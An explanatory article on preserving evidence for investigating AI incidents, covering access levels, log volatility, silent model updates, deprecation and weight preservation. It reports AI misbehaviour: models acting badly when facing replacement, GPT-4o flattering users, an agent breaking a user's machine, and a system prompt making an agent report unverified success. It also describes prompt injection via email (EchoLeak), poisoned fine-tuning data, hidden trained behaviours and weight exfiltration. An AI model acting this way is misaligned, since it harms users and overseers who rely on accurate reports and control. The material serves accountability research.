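# Preserving evidence for accountability after AI incidents and model changes

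## What has to survive for an AI failure to be investigated

Preserving evidence about AI systems means keeping the files, settings and records that people would need to work out what a system did, and why, when it has contributed to some harm. Those people may be employees of the company that built or used the system, regulators, lawyers, or the person who was harmed. Some of the evidence disappears within a fraction of a second, and some lasts for years on the servers of a company that may not want to share it.

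Digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers, has long-established procedures for ordinary machines. An investigator who seizes a laptop can copy its disk and study the copy for as long as the case lasts. An AI system is seldom a single machine that an investigator can seize. A bank or clinic typically rents a model over the internet from another company, software assembles a new input for each request, and the model's owner can replace the model without telling anyone.

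An AI incident sets off an investigation. The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an AI hazard. Under this definition, a system that worked exactly as its makers intended can still cause an incident, so an investigator cannot look only for a bug.

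### The parts of a deployed system

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the central evidence to preserve. Nobody can run the model again without them, and an investigator can also use them to compare the model with an earlier version or test whether someone planted a behaviour during training. Providers release models as snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions, but they also offer aliases, names that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. A customer whose records contain only the alias may not know which model ran. The provider eventually announces the model's deprecation and then retires it, which ends access to the model even if someone keeps the weights.

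Everything that shapes the model's input must also survive. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that an operator, such as the bank, gives the model before the user's message. An investigator can read it to check whether the operator asked for the bad behaviour or forgot to forbid it. Many systems also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to the input (a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A single false document in the store can cause a sound model to give a harmful answer.

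The assembled context is the full text that the model received for one request, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, retrieved passages, and results from other programs. This is where an investigator would find a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or email, hoping the model will follow it. The system prompt and the retrieval store alone show only what could have gone into the context.

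An AI agent is a system that acts as well as answers, using tools such as a browser, a program that runs code or a bank account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's machine that made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable. To explain such a failure, an investigator needs to know which permissions the agent had, which commands it issued and what those commands returned. All of this information comes from logs, which are timestamped records of inputs, outputs, actions and settings. Software automatically deletes most logs after a set retention period.

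In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers as a personal assistant. It can send email, control a browser and run commands. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, had it carry out a series of actions, and copied the whole disk after each one. They then compared each copy with the previous one to see which files had changed.

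OpenClaw keeps a good deal of the evidence an examiner would need. Its session transcripts hold the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and any change of model during the session. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file. Old configuration files remain as backups, so an examiner can estimate which settings applied on a given day. If a tool call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, the examiner has reason to suspect that someone edited the transcript.

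OpenClaw does not store the assembled context. When its logging software starts up, a cleanup routine deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. Those logs were one of the few places where Gruber and Hilgert could find the list of tools available to the model in a given run. OpenClaw also saves whatever the model's provider returns of the reasoning trace, the text the model generates on the way to an answer. For Claude and Gemini models, that is a summary and an encrypted block, so even an examiner with the entire disk can see only what the provider chose to show of the reasoning. These gaps exist even though OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, where evidence should be easier to preserve. Gruber and Hilgert studied only one version of a fast-changing program, and they did not test how long the stored traces last.

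### Keeping evidence usable

A file is no use in a dispute if the other side can say that someone altered it. The standard protection is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. According to the *message digest* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different value. An investigator who records the hash of a weights file on the day of collection can show years later that the file is the same one, but not that it was the right file to collect.

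An investigation needs a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. Under NIST's definition, this history records each person who handled the item, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the reason for the transfer. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a short manual for system administrators, also recommends recording how the holder stored the evidence and how each transfer happened, including shipping numbers.

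Routine deletion can also destroy evidence, and a legal hold suspends it when someone expects a dispute or an investigation. According to the Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019), a guide from an American legal research institute, the duty to preserve evidence begins when an organisation has notice of a "credible probability" that it will become involved in litigation, or when it seriously considers suing. From then on it must take reasonable steps to keep what is relevant, which can mean switching off automatic deletion, and it can lift the hold once the duty ends. Losing or destroying evidence in breach of that duty is called spoliation. For AI systems, the main weakness of a legal hold is that it may start too late. A hold that begins six weeks after the event cannot recover a log that was deleted after thirty days, and no hold can recover a context that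 nobody stored.

### Who can reach what

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that the first thing to establish in any AI investigation is what the investigator can get at. Earlier work mostly organised the subject by type of system. Their objection is that two people looking into the same failure of the same system can face entirely different tasks. They distinguish three levels of access:

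- White box: the investigator has the weights, the training data, and the configuration and process that produced the model. The usual example is the model's owner examining its own product.
- Grey box: the investigator has the deployment but not the model, which means logs, system prompts, the retrieval store, records of tool calls and the settings that connect them. A company that uses another company's model is in this position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common one, and the one from which people most often first notice an incident.
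- Black box: the investigator has inputs, outputs, timing and whatever else is visible from outside. A regulator who arrives after the event usually starts here, and needs the provider's cooperation to get any further.

The levels describe the available evidence, so the same regulator may have black-box access in one case and grey-box access in another. Real access is also patchier than these levels, since someone may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

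The methods an investigator can use depend on what they can access. With the model's internals, they can compare the weights with a known good copy, look for hidden triggers, or try to trace an output back to the training examples behind it. With the deployment records, they can line up logs by time, reconstruct how a planted instruction reached the model, and attempt a replay, which means running the same model again with the recorded inputs and settings. An outside investigator can send the model test questions or build a surrogate, which is a model that imitates the original. Findings from a surrogate are about the surrogate itself, and there is no agreed way to determine how far they apply to the original.

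### What disappears first

Forensic manuals recommend collecting the evidence that will vanish soonest first. For an ordinary computer, Brezinski and Killalea start with the processor's registers and cache, then move through memory, temporary files and the disk to archival media. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt the idea to AI systems. They rank nine layers, from the most fleeting to the most durable, that correspond to stages in training and running a model.

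| Layer | What it holds | Whether an investigator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's intermediate calculations on the processing chip | Hardly ever: later work overwrites it, and capture usually needs instruments already in place |
| 2. Assembled context | The full text the model received | Only if the serving software logged or intercepted it |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | Requests, responses and commands on their way to tools | Only if someone was capturing traffic at the time |
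| 4. Host memory | The working state of the serving program and the agent software | In principle, though current tools read AI data poorly |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Usually, provided logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval store | The documents and their search index | Yes, but only as the store stands on the day of copying |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved records of actions, and notes the agent keeps for later | Where the agent software saves them |
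| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and saved versions of it | Easily for whoever holds them, and not at all for others |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Seldom outside the original developer |

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence might explain more. OpenClaw fits the ranking fairly well, because its runtime logs (layer 5) are gone in about a day, while its transcripts (layer 7) remain even after deletion. The ranking is still a rule of thumb. A firm that rebuilds its document index every night and keeps its logs for a year would have to swap layers 5 and 6.

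Comparing the ranking with the levels of access shows that the evidence most likely to survive may be out of reach of the person who needs it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility-reachability inversion. For example, when a client loses money on an AI system's advice, layers 1 to 4 have probably gone before she knows that anything is wrong, unless someone else chose to record them. The weights and training data are likely to survive, and may well contain the explanation if the fault arose in training. But they belong to a developer with whom she may have no contract, which leaves her with the conversation on her screen.

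The middle layers can be out of reach too. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reported in September that British Columbia had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in California over a mass shooting in the province. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the company had refused the provincial government's request for the shooter's chatbot history. Such a history belongs with the ordinary logs of layer 5.

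The inversion does not hold in every case. If the cause was a doctored document or an instruction hidden in an email, the deploying company's own records might be enough to explain the failure, and the training data would add little. But nobody knows at the outset which kind of case it is.

### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented example in which a regulated financial advisory firm uses another company's AI agent. The agent has a system prompt, a retrieval store, access to customers' past interactions, and a tool that can carry out transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks, it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. The possible causes are poisoned data used in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples), a corrupted entry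 in the retrieval store, a prompt injection, a model update, and a weakness in the controls on the transaction tool.

With grey-box access, the advisory firm can collect the serving logs, prompts, customer histories, retrieval store, tool-call records and policy-check logs. It freezes the store and exports the records with hashes and timestamps. Its analysts then find that the suspect entry in the store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the policy checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this a medium-confidence finding, which seems about right. The checks did not malfunction, but the firm may have configured them badly.

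The provider can add the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training configuration. It hashes and signs the weights and the data, then uses attribution methods to link the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set. This counts as a high-confidence finding.

The regulator starts with reports of the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can preserve transcripts and the version names the system reported, but it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Using a surrogate, it can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the model or its input caused the behaviour, so its conclusion gets a low grade. Model version attestation, which is verifiable, time-stamped proof of which model and settings produced a given output, would help, but none exists here.

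The firm files an incident report that grades its confidence in each claim separately: high for the poisoned data, medium for the route through the deployment, and low for the behaviour seen from outside. This is sensible, but it depends on the provider's goodwill, because only the provider could find the poisoned data in its own data. If the provider had reported finding nothing, neither the firm nor the regulator could have checked.

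There is also reason to doubt the high grade. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The results of *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) add to the doubt. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often it named the hidden behaviour among ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which feeds the model many varied openings of plain text, collects the continuations, and needs no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or alter the internals helped on some of the easier models but did worse than the best methods that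 didn't use them, and one that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

The two situations differ because the investigator in AuditBench had no training data to search, had no particular incident to explain, and was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which others have since surpassed. Even so, having the weights does not guarantee an answer. The outside methods work only while someone can still run the model, so the result is not a reason to discard the weights.

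Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their scheme as a starting point. Nobody has tested it on a body of real investigations, and the confidence grades in the example come from an invented case whose outcome they chose. Nobody knows how often a real grey-box investigation would reach even medium confidence.

### What developers should keep

If useful records exist only when somebody decided beforehand to make them, the next step is to list which records to make. Ezell and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list for AI agents by asking what could cause an incident and what an investigator would need to test each possible cause. They sort causes into the system itself (its training, system prompt and connecting code), the context (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered), and errors in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted. They group the records an investigator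 would need under three headings.

The first records to preserve are activity logs covering the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including the filters and the code that passes text between components. The logs should also include reasoning traces, timestamps, and anonymised user and session identifiers. Without records for each component, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the model's answer or from a filter that should have stopped it.

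Investigators need a record of the exact model and system version, the runtime settings, such as the random seed, and a change log for each new version that covers the training data, methods and surrounding code. In severe cases, they also need secure access to the same version of the model that was running at the time of the failure.

For tools, the list includes the version, what the agent tried to do with the tool, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this is public documentation, for which the suggestion is to link to archived copies from the time of the incident. Live pages can stop working (link rot) or change (content drift).

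Ezell and colleagues would put version numbers and redacted logs in the public incident report, and have developers keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. They point to Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend something similar: a default period that developers can extend if an investigation needs it, with longer storage where the stakes are higher, as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Logs could still be deleted before a harm that emerges slowly is discovered. The financial agent in the invented case misbehaved for weeks before the transaction that exposed it. Some approved customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may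 then be impossible. Privacy and storage costs are reasons against long retention everywhere. Except where a law such as the EU AI Act requires logging, following the list is voluntary for developers.

Their case study, EchoLeak, gives an idea of how little an outsider can establish without such records. In 2025 a security team, Aim Labs, described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. (Since the public account is of researchers demonstrating an attack, the OECD's word for it might be hazard.)

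From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the attack came in through the inbox and that Copilot's surrounding software did not catch the malicious input or the harmful output. They could not determine how that software works, what its limits are, or what kinds of email would trigger the failure. They also could not tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures need different fixes, and to tell them apart an investigator would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. Even the traces might not settle the question, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

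Public incident databases cannot supply the missing evidence. The OECD's monitor, for example, finds incidents by running language models over news articles, so it contains only what journalists managed to learn. An outsider cannot settle the matter by repeating the attack either, because Microsoft has changed Copilot since the failure. Judging whether the fix was adequate would require Microsoft's documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences from before and after the patch.

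## Models that are retired or changed without notice

Microsoft announced its change to Copilot publicly, but a company that rents a model is often not told when it changes, and its software keeps sending requests to the same model name. An investigator a year later may therefore test a model that did not exist when the harm occurred.

### How a model changes under its users

Suppose a clinic sends patients' questions to a provider's model, and a patient comes to harm after following the answer. How much the clinic can find out depends partly on the model name in its software. If that name is an alias, the provider decides which version of the model it refers to. According to OpenAI's changelog, the alias chat-latest moved to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model providers on what they disclose about changes, and found that DeepSeek's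 alias deepseek-chat had referred to ten documented releases in nineteen months. A clinic that had recorded only the alias would need the exact date of the answer and a reliable changelog to work out which release gave it. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list that matches aliases to their current snapshots.

Requesting a dated snapshot specifies which weights should run, but the provider can still change the safety filters, default settings, hardware or numerical precision. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reviews the documentation and contracts of five providers and one hosting company. In these documents, OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Abraham and Bucknall call a change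 of this kind a silent update if the provider does not disclose it and users get noticeably different behaviour. After a silent update, an investigator has no reason to suspect that there are two versions to compare.

A rollback, in which the provider restores an earlier version, helps users but makes an incident harder to investigate. The faulty version may have run for only a few days and may never have had a public name. Anyone who tests the system afterwards will find it behaving normally.

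A deprecation notice leaves the model available for now but sets a deadline for testing it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic promises 60 days. Facchini found no stated minimum for Google's stable models. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. Notices can also be unclear. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the shutdown list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated snapshot behind it, so customers couldn't tell whether the snapshot would be shut down too.

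When access to a model ends, requests to it usually fail, as they do on Anthropic's service, which returns an error. It is worse for the evidence if the provider redirects requests to another model. Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026, and a customer who reads only the model's answers will not notice. Sometimes another host still has the old model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. But a host may use different filters or lower precision, so a test there isn't quite a test of what the clinic used.

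The provider may delete a model's weights without anyone outside the company seeing it happen. An investigator then has only the logs and whatever they can infer from a surrogate model.

### How often models change without notice

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, made unannounced model changes a subject of public argument. The paper compared GPT-4's answers to the same questions in March and June 2023. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become less capable. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", and neither was doing much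 mathematics. In their view, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability.

The objection is right about GPT-4's abilities, but it matters less for accountability, since a patient is harmed by what the model does at the time, not by what it could have done. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared openly different versions, which is a more serious limitation here. Their results show how much a model's behavior can change under an alias, but not that a provider changed a model while keeping the same version name.

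To detect an unannounced change to a model, a researcher needs a trustworthy copy to compare against. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had one because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. They gave the same prompts, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article to continue, to each endpoint and to a model running Meta's weights, and collected about ten completions per prompt from each. They then counted the positions at which the text of the completions matched. If completions from the same source match each other more often than they match completions from the other source, by more than chance would explain, the endpoint is not serving the same distribution of answers as Meta's weights.

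Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. The test allowed for two commonly accepted levels of numerical precision, so a host did not fail merely for using the lower one. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and the answers from its smallest Llama model were about as far from Meta's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. An audit cost less than a dollar. The test could not identify the cause, and a large distance did not always mean worse answers. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed everything, and the paper discloses this.)

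Chauvin and colleagues looked for model changes over time by tracking log probabilities, the numerical scores a model gives to the most likely next tokens, or fragments of text. Some providers return these scores with each answer. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the scores for the first token of each reply. The scores vary even when nobody has changed anything, because many customers' requests share the same chips. The researchers therefore averaged each token's score over 24 readings, compared it with the average over the next 24, and flagged a change only when the difference was at least twelve standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

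The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which one might have expected to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Nobody has confirmed the 37 cases. The figure may also be too low, because the threshold was strict and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, return these scores. Anthropic and Google were not among the ten providers.

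The evidence that OpenAI's models did not change unannounced covers only part of 2025. Facchini tested one OpenAI snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, in September 2025 and again a year later with the same set of prompts. Each prompt asked the model how much money to invest in a start-up, and the founder's name and university varied between requests. Across 5,400 requests per round, the pattern of nine measured biases had changed (p = 0.005). For instance, the advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable further change, so ordinary run-to-run variation probably does not explain the result. The joint result passed the strictest test, but no individual bias did.

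Facchini's study is also missing some evidence. In 2025 the software did not save the model name returned with each response, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The claim that gpt-4.1 gave those answers therefore depends on the code that sent the requests. Facchini designed the first round to test how founders' characteristics affect investment decisions, and took up the question of changing models only later. A clinic would be in much the same position, since it keeps records for its daily work and learns only after an incident which ones it should have saved.

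Detection has become cheaper since. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the text of the answers. They set the randomness of the model's output (its temperature) to the minimum, so that it always picks the token with the highest score, and look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. On these prompts, even a tiny change to the weights can change which token the model picks. Such prompts were easy to find on most of the services they tested, and monitoring costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods. As motivation, they cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

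A fault that affects only some requests is particularly hard to trace afterwards. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with a provider that secretly answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. Its method can check for this with 200 test requests and less than 16 cents in fees, but the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to score each answer. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, it will write about 20 of the 200 test answers, but no such audit can establish which model wrote the answer the patient followed. Buying access through a reseller adds doubt about which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, including one whose supposed GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official model's.

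All of these methods compare the current model with a past sample or a reference copy, so they are of little use to someone who starts thinking about evidence after an incident, unless someone else kept a sample. A clinic could protect itself by saving a few hundred answers to fixed prompts every month, along with the model name returned each time. It should read its contract first, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in terms broad enough to discourage outside testing.

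The providers could remove much of the doubt themselves. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request is the one that the company evaluated. One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so the obstacle is not purely technical. (Cryptographic proof that a given version produced a given answer is harder, and a later section takes it up.)

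### GPT-4o: a four-day version and a long retirement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas, fed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to soften the behaviour and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It later said it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It also said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

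The update is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of its own mistake, but outsiders still cannot examine the model. It ran for about four days, with two different system prompts, under a name that also covered several earlier and later versions. Someone who took its advice on 26 April has at most a transcript. A similar user would be no better off today. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven providers that run both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses.

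OpenAI then retired GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 and, as Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation*, brought it back after a public outcry. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* that developers would lose access to the ChatGPT version. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users two weeks' notice. OpenAI scheduled the oldest developer snapshot, from May 2024, to end on 23 October 2026, and the last two, from August and November 2024, to end on 14 January 2027. In early December 2026, developers can therefore still query GPT-4o, but not the versions that most people used in ChatGPT.

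Some users have asked OpenAI for GPT-4o's weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, described a proposal of 7 October that OpenAI publish them as an archive but keep the training data and methods secret. The user who proposed this complained that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to let go. These users want GPT-4o back because they liked it, but an archive would be equally useful to investigators.

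People who blame GPT-4o for a death have a stronger claim to its preservation. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's conversations with the model, and other families have followed. There appears to be no public record of a court ordering OpenAI to keep the model itself, or of a claimant asking for this, though lawyers often make such requests in private letters. The best-known preservation order against OpenAI, from a copyright case in New York, covered output logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, as Duane Morris's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains. OpenAI may already have a duty to keep GPT-4o's weights because of the lawsuits, and it may well be keeping them, but its public deprecation policy contains no promise to do so.

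### Promises to keep the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons: some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers want to study old models, and, most speculatively, the models themselves might have interests that retirement affects. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and keeps the transcript.

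Anthropic did not list accountability among its reasons for promising to keep the weights of its released models, and the promise only partly serves that purpose. The company has not promised to let investigators, courts or injured people use the weights, and it did not mention the filters, system prompts and serving software that also shaped the models' behaviour. It is also unclear whether a version that was live for four days, like the flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, would count as a released model. Still, a company that has kept the weights can produce them if a court orders it to years later.

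Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic announced its retirement on 30 June 2025 and carried it out on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explained that paying subscribers could still use the model and that developers could apply for access. This is close to ideal for an investigator, who needs only a subscription to question the retired model. However, Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were especially fond of it, and does not commit to doing the same for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, became unavailable on Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

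OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made a comparable pledge publicly. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which could help a company defending a lawsuit if it can afford it. Google's terms, as Facchini reads them, let it discontinue any developer service at any time without liability. Meta and xAI have published the weights of some of their models. This doesn't protect evidence about the models they have kept private, but for the published ones it works better than a promise, because thousands of people hold copies and no single company can delete them all.

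Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have made an unconditional promise to keep its models' weights. In Haggstrom's example, Anthropic discovers some months after release that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. If Anthropic kept the weights, thieves could steal them, or the model or another AI system could smuggle them out. The argument is good for a small number of models, but investigators would most want to examine those same models if something had already gone wrong. A reader replied to Haggstrom with a sensible compromise: store the weights offline in a secure facility, let safety researchers study them there, and set a date for deletion.

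### What it costs to keep a model

Companies retire models mainly because of cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. A rough calculation shows that this is a reason to stop serving an old model, but not to delete it.

If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored as a two-byte number, its weights occupy 2 terabytes and fit on a single ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, one copy in cloud storage costs $480 a year, and three copies in different places cost $1,440. A company with thirty such models would pay only about $43,000 a year to keep three copies of each.

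To answer questions, the model must be loaded into the memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 25 of them. These chips usually come in machines of eight, so the company needs four machines, or 32 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, they cost about $560,000 a year, even if nobody uses the model. Thirty models would cost nearly $17 million a year. Newer chips with more memory reduce the number needed, and heavy traffic increases it, but serving the model costs about a thousand times as much as storing one copy.

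An investigator doesn't need the model all year, and a week on the same 32 chips would cost about $10,800, which is small compared with the legal fees in a serious case. That figure excludes engineers' time, which may well cost more. Besides the weights, running the model requires the code that defines its structure, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the settings, and serving software that works with the available chips. Companies often rewrite their serving software, and an update that speeds up new models can break old ones.

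Engineers can pack the model and its software into a container, a bundle that runs without the rest of the company's systems. This helps for some years, until the chips the model was built for wear out or disappear from data centres. On different chips, the revived model may also give slightly different answers, which is a problem for investigators attempting a replay too. It would be prudent to store some prompts with the answers the model gave while it was in service, so that whoever revives it can use a comparison like Gao and colleagues' to check whether it still behaves the same way.

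None of this helps if the company holding the only copy goes out of business. Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and it appears in a blog post, not in a contract with customers. If an AI company fails, an administrator can sell its weights, and the buyer may not want to pay to store old models that earn nothing. Software customers have long dealt with this risk through escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy and releases it on agreed conditions, such as insolvency or a court order. An AI company could do the same with encrypted weights, but it would be trusting an outsider with its most valuable trade secret. The escrow agent would also need the serving software and the test answers, because nobody could run the 2 terabytes of weights on their own.

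## Edits to system prompts and settings

A provider can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt, even if it keeps every snapshot of the model. Each word of the model's answer depends on all the text before it, and the system prompt comes first in every conversation. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority over users' requests. An edit can therefore affect every user at once while the model's name and weights stay the same. Ezell and colleagues point out that a fault in a system prompt can thus cause a whole class of incidents.

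Changing a few words in a system prompt may be enough to change how a model behaves. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok 4, the model behind its chatbot, to avoid searching the web when users asked about its identity. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted that xAI later added "even when asked" to stop users from overriding the rule. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial products, one of which had the model assume that a command had worked if the expected output did not appear. An agent with that instruction could report that a backup had succeeded when it never ran. If the developer then deleted the instruction and kept no copy, the agent would work properly and nobody could explain the earlier failure.

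A company that writes its own system prompt may not know all the instructions its model receives. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API when the request did not contain it, even if he supplied a system prompt. OpenAI was apparently adding its own instructions, which a customer's records would not include.

### Other settings that change without a new model

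Providers can change what users get through several other settings:

- **Filters.** A filter can block a message or add text to it. In Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for that model, the published prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic may send the model when an automatic check flags something.
- **Routing.** The same prompt explains that Anthropic redirects some questions for its Fable models to Opus 5, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user can select one model and get an answer from another.
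- **Tool permissions.** An agent that could only draft emails last week may be able to send them today.
- **Memory.** In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory began to work across both chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. It is on by default for individual plans and off for company plans, so two people can ask the same question and get answers based on different background information.
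- **Retrieval contents.** Replacing one document in the store can change every answer that relies on it.
- **Sampling temperature.** A higher setting makes the answers more random.

An investigator may be unable to reproduce a harmful answer if the temperature setting has changed since the incident. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the harmful one scores four units lower on the model's logarithmic scale. At a temperature of 1, the model picks it about once in 56 tries. At 0.5, the gap doubles to eight units and the model picks it about once in 3,000. If the incident happened at 1, an investigator who runs a hundred tests at 0.5 will probably conclude that the complaint was mistaken.

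### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Grok also replies to posts on the social network X when users mention its account. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed, and the replies continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI then blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

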